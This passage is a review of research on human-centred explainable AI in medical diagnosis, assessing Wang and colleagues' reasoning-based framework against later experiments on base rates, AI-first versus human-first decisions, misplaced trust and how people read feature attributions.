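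This is a good idea, but a doctor could easily misuse the figure. About 7.8% of the patients in Harutyunyan's training data had shock. If low blood pressure occurs in 80% of patients with shock and 15% of the others, the prevalence of shock among patients with low blood pressure is 31%. A doctor who starts from 31% and raises it because this patient's blood pressure is low would count the same evidence twice and arrive at 71%. Narrow groups also contain few patients, so a figure for women over 80 with low blood pressure and a fever may be based on only a few cases.

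### Explanations for testing hypotheses

The paper's most ambitious lesson is that explanations should help people generate and test hypotheses. Miller had argued for contrastive explanations backed up by counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues agree, but they think an explanation may still suggest several causes, leaving the user to infer the most likely one, often by forming and discarding a series of hypotheses.

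For example, a system might explain that it predicted shock and not pneumonia because the patient's blood pressure was low. A doctor who suspects internal bleeding needs to know what else she should find if she is right, and what would count against that diagnosis. The tool could help only if bleeding was among its diagnoses and the relevant evidence was among the vital signs it used. Miller (2023) went further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and proposed replacing recommendations with evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses. In *Diagrammatization*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) had the AI generate and test hypotheses itself.

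The sessions give this lesson some support. Wang and colleagues saw doctors alternate between forward and backward reasoning as they formed and checked hypotheses, which they describe as the hypothetico-deductive method. This is in tension with their warning against backward reasoning, which they blame for P3's mistake. The difference may be that P3 took his hypothesis from the AI, whereas the other doctors began with their own.

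The doctors used many kinds of explanation, so the paper also calls for research on combining several into one. The combined explanation would have to avoid overloading people. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) says clinicians generally like explanations, but it lists high cognitive load among the problems that remain for them.

### The study's limits as evidence

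Wang and colleagues describe the exercise as a first step in evaluating the framework. It was a sensible way to find design faults, since one doctor's confusion over blood pressure is enough to reveal a problem. But it cannot show that the explanations improved diagnoses, because every doctor had the same tool and nobody scored their accuracy with and without it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of intensive care clinicians choosing sepsis treatments, did include decisions made without AI.

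The study also did not measure any of the four biases. The doctors who avoided the AI's prediction already knew, before seeing any explanation, that it could sway them. The researchers used the framework's own concepts to interpret what the doctors did. A team that expects hypothetico-deductive reasoning may well find it in a doctor's remarks, and no independent analyst checked the themes.

Thinking aloud may have changed the doctors' behaviour too. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge the fat content of meals with an AI's help. The AI explained its answers either by listing ingredients or by showing similar meals. In an online experiment, 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but 8 of the 11 people who thought aloud in person preferred the one that showed similar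 meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Still, a doctor describing her reasoning to two researchers is likely to pay more attention to a chart than she would on a busy ward.

The online experiment is also a reason not to rely on what users say they want. When the AI was wrong, participants judged 63% of meals correctly if they saw similar meals, but only 48% if they saw the ingredient lists that most of them preferred. The doctors' requests for raw data and conditional prevalence may be good, but only a test of their diagnoses could confirm that.

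The participants' inexperience further limits the findings. According to the framework, experts and novices reason differently, and these doctors were early in their careers and new to intensive care. A consultant might ignore the explanations or make better use of them.

Wang and colleagues knew that some of the AI's predictions and explanations might be wrong, but they left this outside the scope of the study. The most serious gap is therefore that they did not test whether the framework's remedy for misplaced trust, showing the inputs and the certainty, helps a doctor reject a bad prediction.

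## Have later studies and critics borne the framework out?

By 2022 other researchers had also begun to base explanations on theories of human reasoning. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list this as one of three ways to make XAI fit its users. They say this work is at an early stage and name Miller's review of the social sciences as its best example. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, describe Wang and colleagues' framework as a first attempt at guidance for user-centred XAI, but they also criticise it. Some later experiments tested ideas similar to the framework's remedies, but they did not test the framework itself.

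### Base rates and a skewed AI

The framework's remedy for availability bias is to show how common each diagnosis is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI's estimates of these frequencies are distorted, using AI advice without explanations. Their 46 participants, mostly without medical expertise, decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that did not clearly point to any of the three. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

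For each patient, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. They did this 60 times with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 times with one whose training cases were about 90% dengue. Half of each AI's advice was wrong, so the two AIs made the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds.

Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity. Advice from the balanced AI multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, while advice from the skewed AI multiplied them by about 1.58 (0.79 × 2.00). With the skewed AI, participants' first guesses also drifted towards dengue over the trials. They seem to have absorbed the rate of dengue implied by the AI's advice.

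This shows the risk of taking the base rate from the training data, as Wang and colleagues do. With that method, users of the skewed tool would have seen a base rate of 90% for dengue. A figure from the population the doctor treats would have exposed the problem.

The experiment also suggests that telling people the base rates once, in words, does not protect them. But every group was told the base rates, so the experiment cannot show how much the information helped. A figure beside each diagnosis might work better. Von Felten and colleagues suggest icon arrays, grids of small symbols that show how many people in a group are affected.

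The results show which way the advice shifted participants' diagnoses, but not whether it made them better at diagnosis. Even the balanced set contained the three diseases in equal proportions, so a participant who relied on the stated base rates would have misdiagnosed many of the dengue patients.

### Deciding before the AI does

The framework recommends delaying the AI's prediction, and most of the 14 doctors in the 2019 study chose to delay it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting a recommendation. Participants had to decide first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. Miller reports that these designs slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with ordinary explanations. But overall performance did not differ significantly, and participants liked these designs least.

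The first design is close to the framework's remedy, so the result gives it modest support. The participants were members of the public doing an everyday task, and doctors who want to protect their own judgement may mind the delay less.

Everyone in the dengue experiment gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but the skewed AI still influenced their first guesses about later patients. Neither team of researchers was looking for this limit to deciding first. Delaying the AI's advice can protect a doctor's judgement of the current patient, but it may not protect her from the influence of a biased tool over months of use.

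### Explanations that increase misplaced trust

Wang and colleagues recommend showing the system's inputs and certainty to prevent misplaced trust. The evidence for showing certainty is fairly good. According to Liao and Varshney, studies have repeatedly found that people are better at judging when to rely on an AI if they see the uncertainty of each prediction than if they see an explanation of the prediction.

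Explanations can also do harm. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model weighted its inputs were worse at noticing its mistakes. In a study of a nutrition recommender, explanations that contained no useful information led to about as much trust as real ones. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

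A good first impression of an AI can also lead people to rely on it too much, according to research that von Felten and colleagues cite. This may have happened to participant P3 in the 2019 study, who made a mistake just after the AI had been right.

Biased AI can mislead clinicians too, even when it explains its advice. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that gave explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations failed to prevent the drop in accuracy, but the figure combines their effect with that of the bad advice, so it does not show whether they made the drop worse.

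A defender of the framework can fairly respond to the apartment experiment that the framework doesn't claim just any explanation will help. It matches each explanation to a particular error, and it doesn't recommend a list of important inputs as the remedy for a bad model. But this defense needs evidence that matched explanations work better than unmatched ones, and the failures of other explanations aren't evidence of that.

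### Too abstract to build from?

Jin and colleagues complain that the framework is too abstract to tell designers how to apply its theories to a particular task. They also argue that guidance based on users' needs alone can produce designs that nobody can build, because the AI lacks the capability or the training data.

Their alternative starts with 12 forms of explanation that existing techniques can produce and lay people can understand, such as similar examples and decision rules. A designer puts each form on a card, and users select and sort the cards to build the explanation they want. Jin and colleagues tried this with 32 lay people on tasks in health, safety, finance and education.

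The complaint about feasibility is mostly unfounded, since Wang and colleagues started from existing techniques and built a working tool with them. The complaint about abstraction is stronger. According to the framework, past cases can counter representativeness bias, but a designer still has to decide how many to show and how to present them. The cards help with such choices, but they reveal what users like, and the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that people can prefer the less useful explanation. Designers could sensibly use the theory to decide which cards to offer, then use the cards to work out the display.

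### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller raises a more basic objection, that the AI gives a recommendation at all. He compares current decision aids to a friend who always announces an answer and then defends it. Even a contrastive explanation only gives the user reasons to prefer the AI's answer over the alternatives, and no reason to think that an alternative might be right.

He would have the tool narrow the options and then give evidence for and against whichever one the user wants to consider. In his example, a tool reduces seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, learns that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

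Miller draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This result supports the framework's emphasis on testing hypotheses, but not its treatment of reasoning that begins with a diagnosis as suspect.

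He also questions how much the biases matter. Schulze and Hertwig have argued that many of them are less common when people can practise a task and get feedback than when they answer one-off questions about a written scenario. If that holds for medicine, some of the framework's remedies address errors that experienced doctors rarely make.

The two proposals overlap. The framework already recommends showing attributions for several diagnoses side by side, with the evidence for and against each. Miller lists feature importance and similar past cases among the tools that could supply his evidence. They disagree mainly about whether the doctor should ever see the AI's conclusion. Hiding the conclusion stops her from fixating on it, but also prevents her from seeing how strongly the AI favours a disease she considers unlikely.

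Miller admits that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, which may exclude many decisions in intensive care.

### Should something else replace XAI?

Afroogh and colleagues want to move beyond XAI altogether. They argue that it faces a paradox, because an explanation faithful to a complex model is too complicated for its users, while one that users can understand leaves out or misrepresents what the model does. They want experts to verify and certify AI systems instead. They compare this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

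Lim and Varshney are among the paper's 49 authors. The paper criticises only explanations that a separate method produces after the model is trained and that aim to build users' trust. It explicitly sets aside human-centred views of XAI, so Lim's co-authorship is less of a reversal than it seems.

Still, the 2019 tool relied on two such methods, SHAP and LORE, and one of the paper's criticisms applies to it. Attribution methods can highlight "suppressor variables", inputs that are unrelated to the outcome but help the model use another input. For example, a model might use room temperature to correct a reading of the patient's skin temperature. A long bar for room temperature would accurately describe the model, but a doctor who took it as a clue to the illness would be wasting her time. The doctors in 2019 used long bars this way, to decide which signs to examine.

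The paradox seems overstated. An explanation such as "low blood pressure raised the predicted risk" can be incomplete and still true. Explanations are also meant to help doctors judge individual predictions, which certification does not do. If a certified tool is right about 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell from the certificate whether her patient is among the other 10%.

Wang and colleagues set aside accountability and perception tasks, and their framework barely covers explanation as a social activity. Liao and Varshney describe work on two of these gaps. In one study, contrastive explanations helped people notice when a model treated similar people of different races differently. In another, users made more informed decisions when a system showed them how their colleagues had responded to the AI's earlier advice and why.

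### An AI that tests the hypotheses itself

In *Diagrammatization*, Lim and colleagues later studied a perceptual task, diagnosing heart disease from sound. Wang and colleagues had wanted explanations to help users test hypotheses, but here Lim's team had the AI test them.

A faulty heart valve can produce a murmur, and how the murmur's loudness changes depends on the fault. A murmur from a narrowed aortic valve gets louder and then fades, while one from a leaking mitral valve stays equally loud. The system locates the murmur in a recording, fits the typical shape for each disease to it, and measures how closely each one matches. A complicated shape can fit almost any murmur, so the system also checks when in the heartbeat the murmur occurs. It combines the result with a neural network's initial prediction and draws the shape for its final diagnosis in red over the recording.

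Seven medical students used the system on 40 cases. They got 32 right on their own and 36 after seeing the AI's diagnosis. After also seeing the explanation, they trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with the murmur diagrams, but in only 5 of 13 with a heat map over a chart of the sound's pitch.

However, the AI was right in every case, so trusting it was always the correct response. One student had not noticed a murmur's rise and fall until the red shape appeared, and said the diagram made sense "without having to think". That is helpful when the shape is right, but a wrong shape could make a student hear a pattern that isn't there, which is the kind of error the 2019 framework was meant to prevent.

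Lim and colleagues describe the results as formative. They did not compare an AI that tests hypotheses with one that leaves the testing to the user, so the study cannot show whether the AI should do the testing, as they propose, or the doctor should, as Miller proposes.

### How people actually read attributions

The framework assumes that people will use an explanation for the kind of reasoning it is supposed to support. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Zhuoyu Wang and Lim (2026) checked how people use two common kinds of explanation. (Zhuoyu Wang is not the framework's first author.) They tested 335 people online on forward simulation, in which a person predicts the AI's output for a case. Each case had five inputs.

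One group never saw explanations. Another saw feature attributions, and a third saw importance scores, which show only the inputs that supported the prediction. The two groups that saw explanations took the test both with and without them on screen. The table gives the share of correct answers for the no-explanation and feature-attribution groups.

| Data | Never saw attributions | Attributions on screen | Trained with attributions, tested without |
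|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 68.4% | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Forest Cover | 58.0% | 94.7% | 56.6% |
| Wine Quality | 61.3% | 83.8% | 66.7% |

The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look because attributions come close to revealing the answer. Participants could add up the bars on each side and choose the larger total, and their answers were consistent with that strategy. Someone can do this without learning anything about how the AI treats wine.

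The last column is a better test of what people learned, and the benefit there is much smaller. None of the three differences from the first column is statistically significant, and the one for the forest data is slightly negative. This gives some support to the 2019 claim by Lim's team that attributions do not help people predict and control what an AI will do.

Importance scores led to more varied reasoning. In 22% to 35% of sessions, people's answers best fitted a strategy that ignored the scores and relied on a few input values. Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred this by fitting models of each strategy to the answers, so this finding is less certain than the accuracy figures. They excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so ordinary users may well make less use of such scores. A designer who follows the framework's pathway to the right explanation therefore still has to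 check whether people reason with it as intended.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested two other kinds of explanation, rules and weights, on 340 people. They found that weights helped most with wine and rules helped most with mushrooms. Participants found it harder to flip the AI's output by changing an input than to predict the output.

Both experiments measure how well people understand the AI, not whether they make better decisions with it. Liao and Varshney warn that people who succeed at predicting an AI's output may not do as well on real tasks. For example, a doctor who can predict that the AI will output "shock" still has to work out whether the patient is in shock. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge this gap.
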